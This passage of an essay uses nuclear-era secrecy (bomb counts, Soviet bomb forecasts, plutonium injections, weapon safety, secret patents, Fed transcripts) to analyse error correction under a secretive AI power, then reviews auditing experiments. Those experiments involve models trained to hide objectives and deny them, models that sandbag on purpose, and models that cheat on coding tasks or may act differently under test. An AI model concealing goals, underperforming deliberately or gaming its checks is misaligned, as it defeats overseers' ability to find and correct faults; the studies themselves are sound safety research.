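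Top military leaders did know the figures, but the officers who planned for war often worked without them. In September 1945, when there was material for one or two bombs, air force planners asked for at least 123 and ideally 466. Those numbers were a wish rather than an estimate, but they suggest how far the plans were from production. In 1947 General James McCormack, who ran the Commission's weapons division, agreed with a colleague on the military side that strategic planners still lacked the background to give the Joint Chiefs of Staff sound advice. The fuss when the War Department published a study of the bomb's effect on national security also dismayed McCormack, who did not see how anyone could answer such questions intelligently without discussing them in public.

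The planners were also guessing about the president's intentions. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) recounts that almost three years after Hiroshima, the government had no official policy on when it would use the bomb or who would give the order. The armed forces assumed they would use it in the next war, while Truman was telling the Commission that he never wanted to use it again. In the spring of 1948 the Secretary of the Army asked for a decision, and that September Truman tacitly approved a top-secret paper that left the choice to the president alone. It was the first official document to establish this rule. A small group of officials adopted the rule in a paper that citizens could not read, and later presidents kept it long after the emergency that produced it had ended.

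Hewlett and Duncan describe the problems behind the shortage of bombs: worn reactors, a wasteful process for extracting plutonium, scarce ore and the loss of skilled people after the war. Secrecy did not cause the shortage, but it hid it from people who could have pressed for a remedy. Within two weeks of hearing the figures, Truman was willing to consider a test of new weapons and to support the Commission's request for more money. The delay in this case came from how long it took somebody to tell him.

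The US nuclear arsenal peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, but the government did not officially reveal the arsenal's current size until May 2010. Throughout the Cold War, Americans who thought the country had too many warheads, or too few, had to argue without an official count.

### How long the lead would last

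Much of American policy depended on how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. General Groves knew more of the Manhattan Project's secrets than anyone, and in the autumn of 1945 he gave three different estimates. Michael Gordin's history *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts them. In September, Groves told the War Department that the Soviets would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October, he told a House committee five to twenty years. In November, he told senators that the Soviets would need fifteen to twenty years, and more likely twenty, if they worked in complete secrecy. They tested their first bomb on August 29, 1949, less than four years later.

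Others came closer, but most of them also guessed too late:

| Forecaster | Position | Date of forecast | When they expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard | Physicist on the wartime project | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Leslie Groves | Head of the Manhattan Project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, more likely 1965 |
| Arthur Vandenberg | Senator | December 1945 | Perhaps late 1947 |
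| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | Physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Robert Oppenheimer | Wartime director of Los Alamos | April 1948 | Not "for a long time to come" |
| Arthur Compton | Wartime head of the Chicago laboratory | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | Intelligence agency | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |
| William Laurence | Journalist with inside access | November 1948 | About 1952 |

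According to Gordin, people with more access to secrets tended to expect a longer wait for the Soviet bomb, and they were further from the truth. Part of his explanation is that Groves knew, as most forecasters did not, that the United States and its partners had secretly bought 97% of the world's known uranium. The purchases did slow the Soviet project, but known uranium was a small part of what was in the ground, because the metal had few uses before the war and hardly anyone had looked for it. A geologist who had heard Groves's reasoning might have pointed this out, though most people at the time thought uranium was rare.

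Secrecy also made it hard for forecasters to compare their reasons. Intelligence agencies could not pool what they knew, and the air force and navy each found evidence for the date that suited its own budget. "Five years" became a popular answer, and people who had said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1949. Some meant five years to a first test and others may have meant five years to a usable stockpile, so in Condorcet's terms they may not have been voting on the same question. The forecasts seemed to confirm one another, but nobody could see how little the arguments behind them had in common.

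Yet secrecy explains only part of the error. The CIA was outside the inner circle of the Manhattan Project, and less than a year before the first Soviet test, its estimate of the most likely date was still almost four years too late. Gordin thinks nearly everyone overlooked Stalin's ability to force an entire economy toward the bomb at the expense of civilians. Publishing every American file would not have revealed this, because the facts were in Moscow. Groves's long estimate may also owe more to his profession than to his clearance. He built enormous projects, had a low opinion of Soviet engineers, and was right that industry would hold the Soviets back more than physics.

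Some people with access to the secrets guessed fairly well. In June 1945, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a group of industrialists convinced the committee advising on the bomb that the American lead in production was three to ten years. The actual lead was about four years. In 1964 American officials, still working in secret, announced a Chinese test a few weeks before it happened. The pattern Gordin describes is suggestive at best, because there were so few forecasters and one of them was a general who was very wrong.

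How this mistake came to light matters more for an AI winner. It was exposed by a rival exploding a bomb, not by an American critic. Truman announced the explosion on September 23, 1949, and by the end of January 1950 he had decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb. A country that misjudges how long its lead will last eventually finds out, provided it still has rivals capable of catching up, so the mistake can last longer when the lead is more decisive.

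### The Smyth Report

The United States made some of its atomic research public in 1945. On August 12, six days after Hiroshima, the War Department released the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that Groves had commissioned from the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It explained the physics of fission and the ways of producing material for a bomb, but left out how to design one.

Scientists soon drew conclusions from the Smyth report. Time's *Heads Up* quotes a group who thought that trained staff in another country could follow any of the routes Smyth described and have bombs in two to five years. That was one of the best forecasts anyone made, and the group could defend it by pointing to a published document. So a secret program can release enough of its science for outsiders to reason well about an important question.

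The report was much less useful to people who wanted to judge how the government was using the bomb. Anyone could read how to separate uranium isotopes, but the chairman of the responsible congressional committee could not learn how many bombs there were. An AI winner might similarly publish papers on how its systems learn but keep quiet about what it has ordered them to do. It would look fairly open, but its critics would still lack the records most relevant to governance.

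### Experiments that officials feared to publish

By early 1947, doctors working for the bomb program had injected 17 hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body absorbs and excretes it. The results later helped set safety limits that workers in the weapons plants needed, but the patients stood to gain nothing. Whether it is acceptable to use some people this way to protect others is a question of values. The program had decided it during the war without asking the public or, as far as any document shows, getting the patients' consent.

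The civilian Commission inherited the results. In December 1946 a senior doctor from the Manhattan Project recommended releasing a report on two of the patients, but the Commission's officials soon overruled him. *The AEC's Reaction* (1995), by President Clinton's Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), reconstructs their reasons. In February 1947 a declassification officer wrote that the report's coldly scientific tone "would have a very poor effect on the public", and warned that without proof of consent the government could face a "devastating lawsuit". That July a declassification officer at Argonne National Laboratory tried again to get the report released, and said the laboratory's biology and health directors thought publication would not harm the national interest. The Commission refused on the grounds that the doctors had not given the plutonium as treatment.

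The Commission reformed its rules in the same year. In April its general manager, Carroll Wilson, wrote that experiments on patients must offer some prospect of benefit, and that two doctors must certify in writing that the patient understood and accepted the treatment. In November he also required the patient's own written informed consent. So officials inside a secret program recognized a moral problem within months of taking over, before any newspaper had mentioned it. This counts against the idea that only outsiders can notice such problems.

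All 17 injections broke both of the rule's conditions, and the Commission treated this as a reason to keep them secret. It released information only about secret experiments that met the rule. ACHRE's *Conclusion* adds that the Commission hardly circulated the rule even among its own researchers. Doctors who had never seen it could not follow it, and patients could not complain that a doctor had broken it.

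In 1950 several of the scientists wrote a full report on the experiment. The public could not see it until 1971, when the Commission downgraded its classification so that people who knew to ask could get a copy. By then the data had been hidden for more than two decades. The motive for hiding them stayed secret for nearly five decades, until the memo about the lawsuit turned up at Oak Ridge in the 1990s.

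ACHRE found the same motive elsewhere. Officials said publicly that they kept secrets only for national security, but privately they cited public relations and legal liability. The Commission sometimes denied sponsoring any human experiments, and researchers used a cover story when they collected the bones of stillborn infants to measure fallout. From 1951, presidential orders limited classification to matters of national security, much as the 2009 order does now. Yet in the early 1970s officials reportedly still cited bad publicity as a reason to withhold details of the injections.

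ACHRE also accepted that some of the secrecy it studied had merit, and found that after about 1950 the government very rarely classified the existence of radiation research on people. Openness does not reliably prevent abuse either. In the Tuskegee study, US government doctors withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis until 1972, and for decades they described the work in medical journals. But the officials of 1947 evidently expected publicity to have consequences, since they chose secrecy to avoid them. Lawsuits and public anger are two ways a society corrects its government's values, and secrecy delayed both until most of the people involved could no longer benefit.

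### Sixteen years on alert

Errors about the weapons themselves also lasted, though for different reasons. The evidence comes mainly from a panel of three physicists who reviewed nuclear weapons safety for the House Armed Services Committee in 1990. Von Hippel's *Nuclear Warhead Safety and the CTB* lists the members as Sidney Drell of Stanford, who led the panel; John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory; and Charles Townes, a longtime government adviser. They had security clearances but did not report to the weapons program.

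An accident such as a fire or crash might set off the ordinary explosive inside a warhead and scatter plutonium over a hundred square kilometers or, in the worst case, cause a nuclear explosion. Since 1968 the standard had been that an accident should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of detonating a warhead. In 1972 engineers at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts of the bombs, developed a way to meet it. They put the firing circuit behind two switches called strong links, which let current through only after the right code and the right pattern of flight. Each has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in an accident, so the chance that both fail is below one in a million if the failures are independent. Another part, the weak link, breaks at a temperature the strong links can survive, so a fire should disable the weapon before it can arm it.

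By 1990, eighteen years later, only 52% of the stockpile had this protection, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990). The panel worried most about the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried while standing ready near runways. Engineers had been warning about it since 1974, when Robert Peurifoy, who directed weapon development at Sandia, and his superior Glenn Fowler put their concerns in writing and recommended that the government modify or retire several older weapons. Over the next fifteen years, Sandia staff briefed thousands of people, many of them senior officials. In 1980 a bomber loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the weapons. In a closed hearing in 1988, the director of the Livermore laboratory told senators that with a different wind the result could have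 been worse than Chernobyl.

Official reviews in 1985 and 1988 also criticized the delays. In January 1990 President Bush heard about the missile's problems, and the military changed how crews handled it but kept it on alert. On May 23, the directors of the weapons laboratories told a Senate subcommittee in open session that the missile should be taken off the bombers. The Roanoke Times (1990) reported that the testimony seemed to surprise both departments responsible for the weapons, and quoted an Air Force spokesman who insisted that the missile was safe. About two weeks later Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took it off alert. The government had not expected to finish replacing it before 1998.

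This history is evidence about whether leaders will act on a warning without outside pressure. In the model of error survival, AI reviewers could match outsiders only if such leaders acted in about 43% of years. If the people responsible for the SRAM-A had been that responsive, it would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of staying on alert for sixteen years after the first warnings. One case is weak evidence, especially when it is well known because it dragged on for so long. Still, experts had found the fault, documented it and warned about it repeatedly, and nothing decisive happened until they did so in public.

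The Drell panel blamed the delay on a system that put military performance and new weapons ahead of repairs to old ones, and did not name secrecy as the cause. The armed service that used a weapon always chaired the groups that reviewed its safety, and most members were officers or civilians who reported to that service. A one-star officer had to run a safety committee that included two-star officers, which the panel thought could endanger his career. The Energy Department's top weapons post had lacked a permanent holder for more than three years. Secrecy probably contributed by keeping these arrangements from getting the sort of attention they received in May 1990.

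Secrecy also hampered the engineers. Peurifoy later said he had not known about many accidents because he had no access to the information. People who design safety devices need to know how weapons have burned and crashed, and compartmentalization kept some of this information from them.

The panel also reported that designers had underestimated the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation for some warheads. Until the late 1980s they simulated explosions in two dimensions. When faster computers made three-dimensional simulations possible, they found that the older models had been inadequate and sometimes misleading. Outside scrutiny would not have revealed this much sooner without those computers. The laboratories found the mistake themselves, and the government responded quickly in at least one case. Officials discovered a problem with the W-79 artillery shell in early 1988, according to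 the Los Angeles Times (1990). The panel praised the rapid repair of nuclear artillery shells as exemplary.

The panel was less happy about a choice the program had made knowingly. In 1983 designers chose an ordinary explosive for the W-88, the warhead for the new Trident submarine missile, and placed the warheads around a rocket motor that could itself detonate. With a safer explosive, each missile would have had to carry seven warheads instead of eight, use slightly weaker warheads, or lose perhaps a tenth of its range. Cheney maintained in 1990 that the warhead was safe. The panel thought the country should reconsider the decision because the Cold War was ending and people now understood the risks better.

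It also proposed permanent teams of experts to look for faults in every weapon, who could go directly to the leadership if they were ignored. In a dispute, it wanted designers to have to show that a weapon was safe, so a lack of evidence of danger would no longer be enough. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* concluded later in the 1990s that most of the panel's concerns had gone away, largely because the government had retired weapons. That was due in large part to the end of the Cold War.

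No American nuclear weapon had ever exploded by accident, and defenders of the program could cite this as evidence of safety. The Livermore physicist Ray Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called the record "perfect", though von Hippel found little disagreement between Kidder and the panel about the problems in the existing stockpile. But a perfect record is weak evidence when the standard is so strict. The United States had about 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. If they were all equally dangerous, the absence of an explosion is reasonably compatible with a risk of up to 9% per accident, about 90,000 times the official limit. Even counting a thousand weapons in lesser incidents, the figure is about 0.3%, or 3,000 times the limit. A winner that relied on its AI systems' clean record during a few years of use would also have only weak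 evidence of safety.

### Mistakes the program caught itself

The best example of scrutiny from inside comes from the day Truman learned how few bombs he had. At Los Alamos, the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, was meeting Oppenheimer and other advisers to the Commission. Although the subject was as sensitive as any in the country, Bradbury brought a large part of his staff and suspended the usual compartmentalization so that people who worked on different parts of the bomb could speak freely in front of one another.

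Hewlett and Duncan write that the laboratory turned out never to have tested the uranium design used at Hiroshima, and that small changes in production since the war might have made the standard bombs less reliable. The advisers recommended testing new designs in the spring of 1948, and the Commission did so. Wellerstein reports that one of these designs released nearly twice the energy of the first bomb. Oppenheimer told a commissioner by telephone that his colleagues could now see "the bottom of the barrel".

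Everyone in that room had a clearance, so the episode supports the argument for secrecy that insiders can examine their own work. It also suggests that they do it better when they can share information more freely with each other, though the quality of the advisers surely helped. Similar work went on for decades. According to the National Security Archive, a history by Bill Stevens, who led nuclear safety at Sandia, covers many flaws in weapons from the Pershing II missile to the SRAM that prompted his colleagues to push for changes.

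Insiders noticed most of the faults that the archives now reveal. The Commission saw that the injections were indefensible, and Sandia saw that old bombs were dangerous in a fire. These insiders had much less success getting anyone to make amends or pay for repairs. If the same is true of AI, a winner with excellent internal testing could know about many of its mistakes and leave them uncorrected.

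### Files that remain shut

All these cases come from records that someone eventually opened. The Drell panel published its report without the section on individual weapons. Hewlett and Duncan read everything in the Commission's files but had to omit specific numbers from their account of the debates over how many weapons to build. They also could not explain who deserved credit for the key idea behind the hydrogen bomb, and admitted that their published version lacked the evidence for their conclusions.

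ACHRE's work on the government's deliberate releases of radiation into the environment gives some idea of what may still be missing. In late 1993 the official count of these releases was thirteen, but it rose far higher after the departments searched their files more thoroughly. Officials had also kept such poor records that some people living downwind of tests could not find out what had happened to them, and declassification cannot recover measurements that nobody wrote down.

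The bias runs in both directions. Histories of secrecy probably overstate how often secret programs fail, because a fault that engineers quietly fixed in a week leaves few records and leads to no congressional panel. The archives also include no comparable country that built the bomb openly, so there is no baseline for judging the number of mistakes.

We can learn even less from the archives about the harm openness would have done. If the United States had published its bomb count in April 1947, Stalin would have learned that it had no bomb ready to use, a year before he blockaded Berlin. Truman's advisers argued in 1948 that even a slight doubt about American willingness to use the bomb might encourage a Soviet attack, and knowing that no bomb was ready would have raised a larger doubt. Publication might have led to faster repairs, but it might also have led to war. Telling McMahon and his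 committee would have been much less risky, although every extra person who knew the number could have leaked it.

Disclosure would have done far less harm in the other cases. Argonne's directors saw no threat to the national interest in publishing the plutonium results, and an enemy would have gained little from hearing that a missile was unsafe in a fire. The Smyth Report is harder to judge. By Gordin's account, shortages of ore and industry held the Soviets back more than physics did, so an explanation of the physics may have saved them little time. A rival that learned how to train an advanced AI system would still need a great many chips, but it would not have to find uranium ore, so the knowledge might save it more time.

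## Statistical studies of secrecy and disclosure

The nuclear archives contain no openly run bomb program to compare with the secret ones, but researchers have compared the effects of more and less secrecy for patents, a committee and democracies. Nobody has measured error correction directly, so each study provides only indirect evidence about it.

### Eleven thousand secret patents

In July 1940 Congress let the US Patent Office order inventors to keep their inventions secret. A born-secret rule for AI could silence a university researcher in a similar way. The Office withheld the patent for as long as it thought disclosure might harm public safety or defense. From 1941 an inventor who disclosed an invention despite an order risked two years in prison, and nobody could appeal. The Office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25. At the peak, its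 orders covered more than half the applications in radar and cryptography. Between 2005 and 2015, under the peacetime law that followed, the overall rate was about one in 5,000.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) explains that the procedure favored secrecy. Staff from four agencies reviewed the patent applications. Any one agency could have a secrecy order imposed, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office would lift it. After the war, the Office lifted nearly all the orders together on November 30, 1945, leaving fewer than 800 in place, mostly on nuclear inventions.

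Gross relied on differences in how long secrecy lasted, because officials had picked out the more important inventions, which would have skewed a simple comparison of secret and open patents. The secrecy orders ended together, so someone who applied in 1940 had to keep silent for much longer than someone who applied in 1945. Secrecy delayed the average 1940 patent by about two and a half years and the average 1945 patent hardly at all. Gross compared each year's secret patents with open patents from the same year and technical class, then looked at how the gap changed over the war.

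He measures follow-on invention by whether any later patent cited the earlier one. Among firms without government research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were about 13 percentage points more likely to receive a citation than those filed in 1940, after allowing for the trend among open patents. Since about 86% of patents received at least one citation, that is an increase of roughly 15%. The pattern does not appear in patents that officials reviewed but left open. It is also absent from firms' citations of their own patents, which makes sense if the orders kept ideas from people outside the firm. The difference appears in citations from patents filed three or four years after the original and then fades, so secrecy seems to have suppressed follow-on work for some years without causing the inventions to be permanently forgotten.

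Firms with research contracts show no detectable effect, and neither does the sample as a whole. Contractors could ask permission to share secret inventions with others, especially military suppliers, which may explain why they differ from firms without contracts. If so, a restricted group can keep much of the benefit of openness when its members can talk freely with each other, as they could when Bradbury suspended compartments at Los Alamos.

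Secrecy also seems to have kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patent titles. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical edition, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946. By 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. The search covered only one company, and other firms may have sold products that did the same job.

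The most lasting effect was on which firms stayed in a field. Gross compared firms' patenting before and after the war according to the share of their wartime applications in a field that the Office had made secret. Raising that share from near zero to 100% lowered the chance that a firm patented in that field by 27 percentage points in 1946–50 and by about 25 points in 1956–60, the last period he studied. For firms with fewer than 20 prewar patents, the drop was 67 points at first and 40 in the late 1950s.

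These estimates may be too high. Every firm in the sample had at least one secret application, so a firm with a 10% share must have filed at least ten applications in the field, while a firm with a 100% share might have filed only one. Some of the firms with high shares were probably losing interest already. Gross compares each firm with its own prewar record, which corrects for some of this but perhaps not all. Firms may also have kept inventing but relied on trade secrets instead of patents. Gross thinks this is less likely because large firms would then have reacted more than small ones, and they reacted less.

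If the effect is real, it matters for an AI winner because the people who leave a field are often the ones who could have criticized work in it. If the government keeps classifying a university group's findings, the group may move to another subject. By the time the government opens the files ten years later, the group will have lost its expertise, and fewer outsiders will be able to spot a mistake.

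Gross also found good evidence that the orders worked. He took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and tracked their use in the text of other patents and in millions of scanned books. Until 1945, words from secret patents spread no faster than words from open ones. Once the orders ended, use of the words from secret patents jumped and stayed higher. The public evidently did not get the technology early. But a spy would not publish what he copied, so this is better evidence that secrecy prevented leaks than that it prevented theft. Other wartime security measures also helped keep the technology secret.

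The study has two further limits as a guide to a secret AI program. First, Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, which are the most like a winner's secrets. The government exempted them from the 1945 release, and they typically waited almost 12 years for approval. Second, a citation shows that somebody worked on a related invention, but not whether they found anything wrong with the original. Engineers who extend a design often discover its flaws, so citations and the discovery of flaws probably go together, but Gross did not count flaws or repairs.

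### A committee that learned it was on the record

The best evidence that confidentiality can help people deliberate comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, the part of the Federal Reserve that sets US interest rates. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, after pressure from Congressman Henry Gonzalez, most members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Fed quickly agreed to publish the old transcripts and later extended the policy to new ones, with a five-year delay. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publicity would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements", because members would stop trying out half-formed ideas.

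*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) supports Greenspan's concern that publishing the Federal Reserve committee's discussions would inhibit debate. It uses a model in which members worry about their reputations, and compares what members said before and after 1993. Members became less willing to voice disagreement once they knew that outsiders would read it. The 2004 version of the paper reports this both for the current interest rate and for the committee's stated leaning on future policy.

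Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, looked for both benefits and costs of transparency. They used software that sorts words into topics to analyze meetings from 1989 to 1997, and they studied two parts of each meeting separately. Members spend weeks preparing for the discussion of the economy. In the policy discussion that follows, the chairman speaks first and the others react. After 1993, the average member made 16% fewer statements in the policy discussion and asked 29% fewer questions, but used 45% more numbers.

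Those averages could also reflect other changes, such as the state of the economy or the Fed's decision to start lightly editing the transcripts. So Hansen and colleagues also compared members with each other. A newcomer has more need to build a reputation than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, and so should respond more strongly to publicity. The table gives the extra change among newcomers, as a percentage of the committee's average before November 1993.

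| Behavior | Discussion of the economy | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers used | +48% | +78% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
| Estimated chance of voicing no dissent | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers also raised a wider range of topics when discussing the economy and a narrower range when discussing policy. They seem to have prepared more thoroughly and then been more careful about challenging the chairman. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, they found almost none of these effects, which suggests that the newcomers were not already moving in this direction.

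To judge the overall effect, the study measures influence by how well the topics one member raises predict what others discuss later. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by 2% to 12%, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. They conclude that the benefit from better preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity. This conclusion is reasonable, but an influential member can still be wrong, and the study doesn't test whether the committee set interest rates better.

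The evidence on dissent is also weaker than the agreement between the two studies suggests. When Hansen and colleagues used the earlier study's measure of dissent in their own design, the result was in the same direction but not statistically significant. Their preferred measure relies on a reading of the transcripts by Meade (2005), who originally reported a rate of disagreement over interest rates of roughly 30%, against 7.5% in official votes. A revised version of Meade's article gives about 12% for voting members and 19% for those without a vote. Some of the debate may also have moved out of the meetings, since Greenspan sometimes met the Fed's Washington governors privately beforehand. But the main results grew stronger when Hansen and colleagues excluded those governors.

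A winner could fairly cite this research in favor of private meetings. An adviser who suspects that the AI defines "civilian" too narrowly may be more willing to say so if no journalist will ever read the exchange. University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes the chair's role as uniquely powerful, and a winner's leaders would probably dominate their advisers at least as much, which makes the comparison with the Fed more apt.

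But even before 1993, the Fed was more open than a classified AI program would be. It published minutes, and anyone could follow interest rates, inflation and unemployment, so economists with no access to the meetings could still argue that its policy was wrong. The research therefore supports keeping a debate private, but it does not show what happens when a government also hides its decisions and their results.

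### Oversight and success in disputes

The political scientist Michael Colaresi argues in *A Boom with Review* (2012) and in his book *Democracy Declassified* (2014) that scrutiny makes a country stronger, although wartime leaders often assume the opposite. Democracies need to keep some secrets, but voters who cannot see what their government is doing have good reason to distrust it. Colaresi's solution is to let officials keep secrets but make them answer for those secrets later. Voters can then support a secret operation because they expect to find out whether it was justified, and officials have a reason to behave well.

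Colaresi scores democracies on freedom of information laws that cover national security, legislative oversight powers and press freedom. He then uses the Bradley-Terry model, which rates competitors from the results of paired contests. It gives each side an ability score, and a side's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of both scores. He finds that democracies with stronger oversight are more likely to win international disputes, and inflict more enemy casualties, than those with weaker oversight. He also finds that they spend more on their armed forces and have more public support for military action.

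Other explanations fit the same pattern. States with strong oversight may win because they are more competent, or because they are rich enough to afford better weapons. Cautious governments may both create oversight and avoid disputes they would lose. Causation could also run the other way, if countries that feel secure are more willing to let legislators see their secrets. Statistical controls can reduce these problems but not eliminate them, because countries do not adopt oversight at random.

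The argument also lacks evidence for a middle step. In *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* (2018), Bell and Martinez Machain pointed out that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet shown that democracies with this kind of oversight can keep more of their foreign policy secret. Without that evidence, the link between oversight and victory might have nothing to do with secrecy.

Helga Hernes, who once led the Norwegian parliament's oversight committee, questions what the book's scores measure. She notes that oversight committees rarely deal with foreign policy and mostly examine how the state watches its own citizens. A country could therefore score well while its legislators knew little about its military plans. Oversight can also weaken when a war begins. Bilmes (2025), in *The Ghost Budget*, argues that the United States reduced scrutiny of military spending after 2001 by paying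 for its wars with "emergency" funds.

Even if Colaresi is right, winning disputes is a poor measure of how well a country corrects errors. A country can win a war it should not have fought, and a high number of enemy casualties may itself be the mistake. His work does give a government a selfish reason to accept oversight during an AI race, when it still needs taxpayers and soldiers to support it against rivals. Once it has won, and AI systems can do much of the work of taxpayers and soldiers, it needs their support much less.

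### Secrets with an end date

The patent orders that Gross studied lasted at most about five years, the Fed publishes its transcripts after five years, and Colaresi's argument depends on the public eventually learning the truth. So this research is about delayed disclosure, and none of it covers a government that permanently hides its decisions and their results.

Delayed publication can still change behavior well before anyone reads the documents. Hansen and colleagues studied meetings up to 1997, but under the five-year rule the first transcript from the new period could not come out until late 1998. Newcomers were already preparing more carefully before any of the new transcripts were public. Delayed publication has this effect only if officials expect the release and care how it will make them look. Leaders who control the archive and expect to stay in power indefinitely might do neither.

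Disclosure also has to come while people can still act on what they learn. In the survival model, an error became irreversible after five years, so records released on the Fed's schedule would arrive just too late, and a fixed disclosure date would have to be earlier. Delay matters less for deliberations than for decisions and results. The public can wait to learn which adviser objected to the AI's notion of a civilian, but someone outside the program needs to know soon that this notion is why the port town lost power.

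## Experiments on how access affects the finding of faults in AI

Tracing the blackout to the AI's notion of a civilian requires access to the AI, and researchers have recently begun to measure how much the kind of access matters. They mostly use *auditing games*, in which one group trains a fault into a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the organizers know what the fault is, they can count how often examiners miss it. Historians of the nuclear program can't count missed faults, because they know only about the ones that somebody eventually recorded.

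### Looking for planted faults

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers, then trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams that examined the model found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

Four teams are too few to prove much. Even if we treat each team as an independent trial, three successes out of four are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. A team that fails may have had too little access, too little time or the wrong people, and we can't tell which from a single game. The organizers also can't repeat the game with the same teams, because they now know the answer.

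Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using an AI agent as the examiner. They made 56 versions of an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, and trained them not to confess. Some versions subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic but treat everyone else normally. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of about 11,600 investigations. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses about the hidden behavior was right.

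With ordinary chat, the agent found the hidden behavior 35.5% of the time. It did best, at 58%, when it could also have the model continue raw text outside the chat format, using a wide variety of openings written by a second AI. Tools for reading or altering the model's internal workings helped less. They raised the success rate from about 40% to 47% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but the agent did slightly worse with them than with chat alone on versions trained more strongly not to confess. One tool meant to make the model more honest cut the overall rate to 22%. The model often admitted to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

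This result is fairly good news for anyone who wants both secrecy and scrutiny, because the most productive tools require flexible ways to query the model but not a copy of its weights. The result may not hold for long, since a more capable agent could probably get more out of the internal tools. The baseline for the comparison is also chat access, which the public would not have if the winner classified its model.

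Successful alignment would also change the task. Before they were trained not to confess, many of the models readily admitted their hidden behavior when asked, and an aligned AI should be at least as frank with its controllers. But if they asked the winner's AI whether it protects civilians, it would honestly say yes. To find the fault, somebody would have to think of asking about dockers. The agent in *AuditBench* also struggled with this step. It could often check a guess, but might not come up with the right one even when it had relevant evidence.

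### Permission to train the model

Examiners sometimes learn more if they can train the model themselves. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of three or four people five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests. The team had the weights but no information about the models' training. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one model correctly, while coin flips would have averaged two and a half. It missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three normal ones.

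The team then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single worked example was enough to reveal the abilities hidden by one of the two deliberately underperforming models, and the team finished with two correct verdicts out of five. It ran out of time before trying this on the task where the other model was underperforming. Later analysis suggests that the same training would have exposed that model too.

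One team and a handful of models can't establish an error rate, and the people who built these models were trying to fool the examiners, which is harder to deal with than an honest mistake. But the survival model assumes that leaders act on a finding with a fixed probability *q*, and the false accusations suggest that *q* depends on the reviewer's record. In the first round, the team raised three false alarms along with its one correct accusation, and leaders would probably start to ignore a reviewer like that. *AuditBench* hides the same problem by allowing ten guesses.

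Outsiders also lack the instructions, tools and computer code that surround a model in daily use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave this material to an automated auditor testing whether models cheat on programming tasks. Its tests became much harder to distinguish from real use, and their realism score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, so an auditor without the material would have reached much the same conclusion. The material might matter more for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

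| Access | Result | Do examiners have to work with the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Agent finds the hidden behavior 35.5% of the time | No |
| Free choice of the text the model continues, with help from a second AI | Up to 58% | No |
| Reading or altering internal workings | From 40% to 47% on the easiest models, but about 4 points below chat on the more resistant ones | Yes |
| Training the model | Correct verdicts rise from one in five to two in five | Yes |
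| The developer's own instructions, tools and code | More realistic tests, but no significant change in the cheating rate | No |

### AI reviewers with a score to improve

A winner might give all this access to AI reviewers inside the program and none to outsiders. The worked example assumed that each AI reviewer had a 50% chance of finding an error in a given year. The success rates in *AuditBench* make that assumption look reasonable for planted faults, at least on average.

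AI can also repair some known faults well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, chose ten familiar problems, such as deception, leaking private information and telling users what they want to hear. Existing tests can score a model on each problem. For each one, five agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, checked the model's score and tried again. On all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen.

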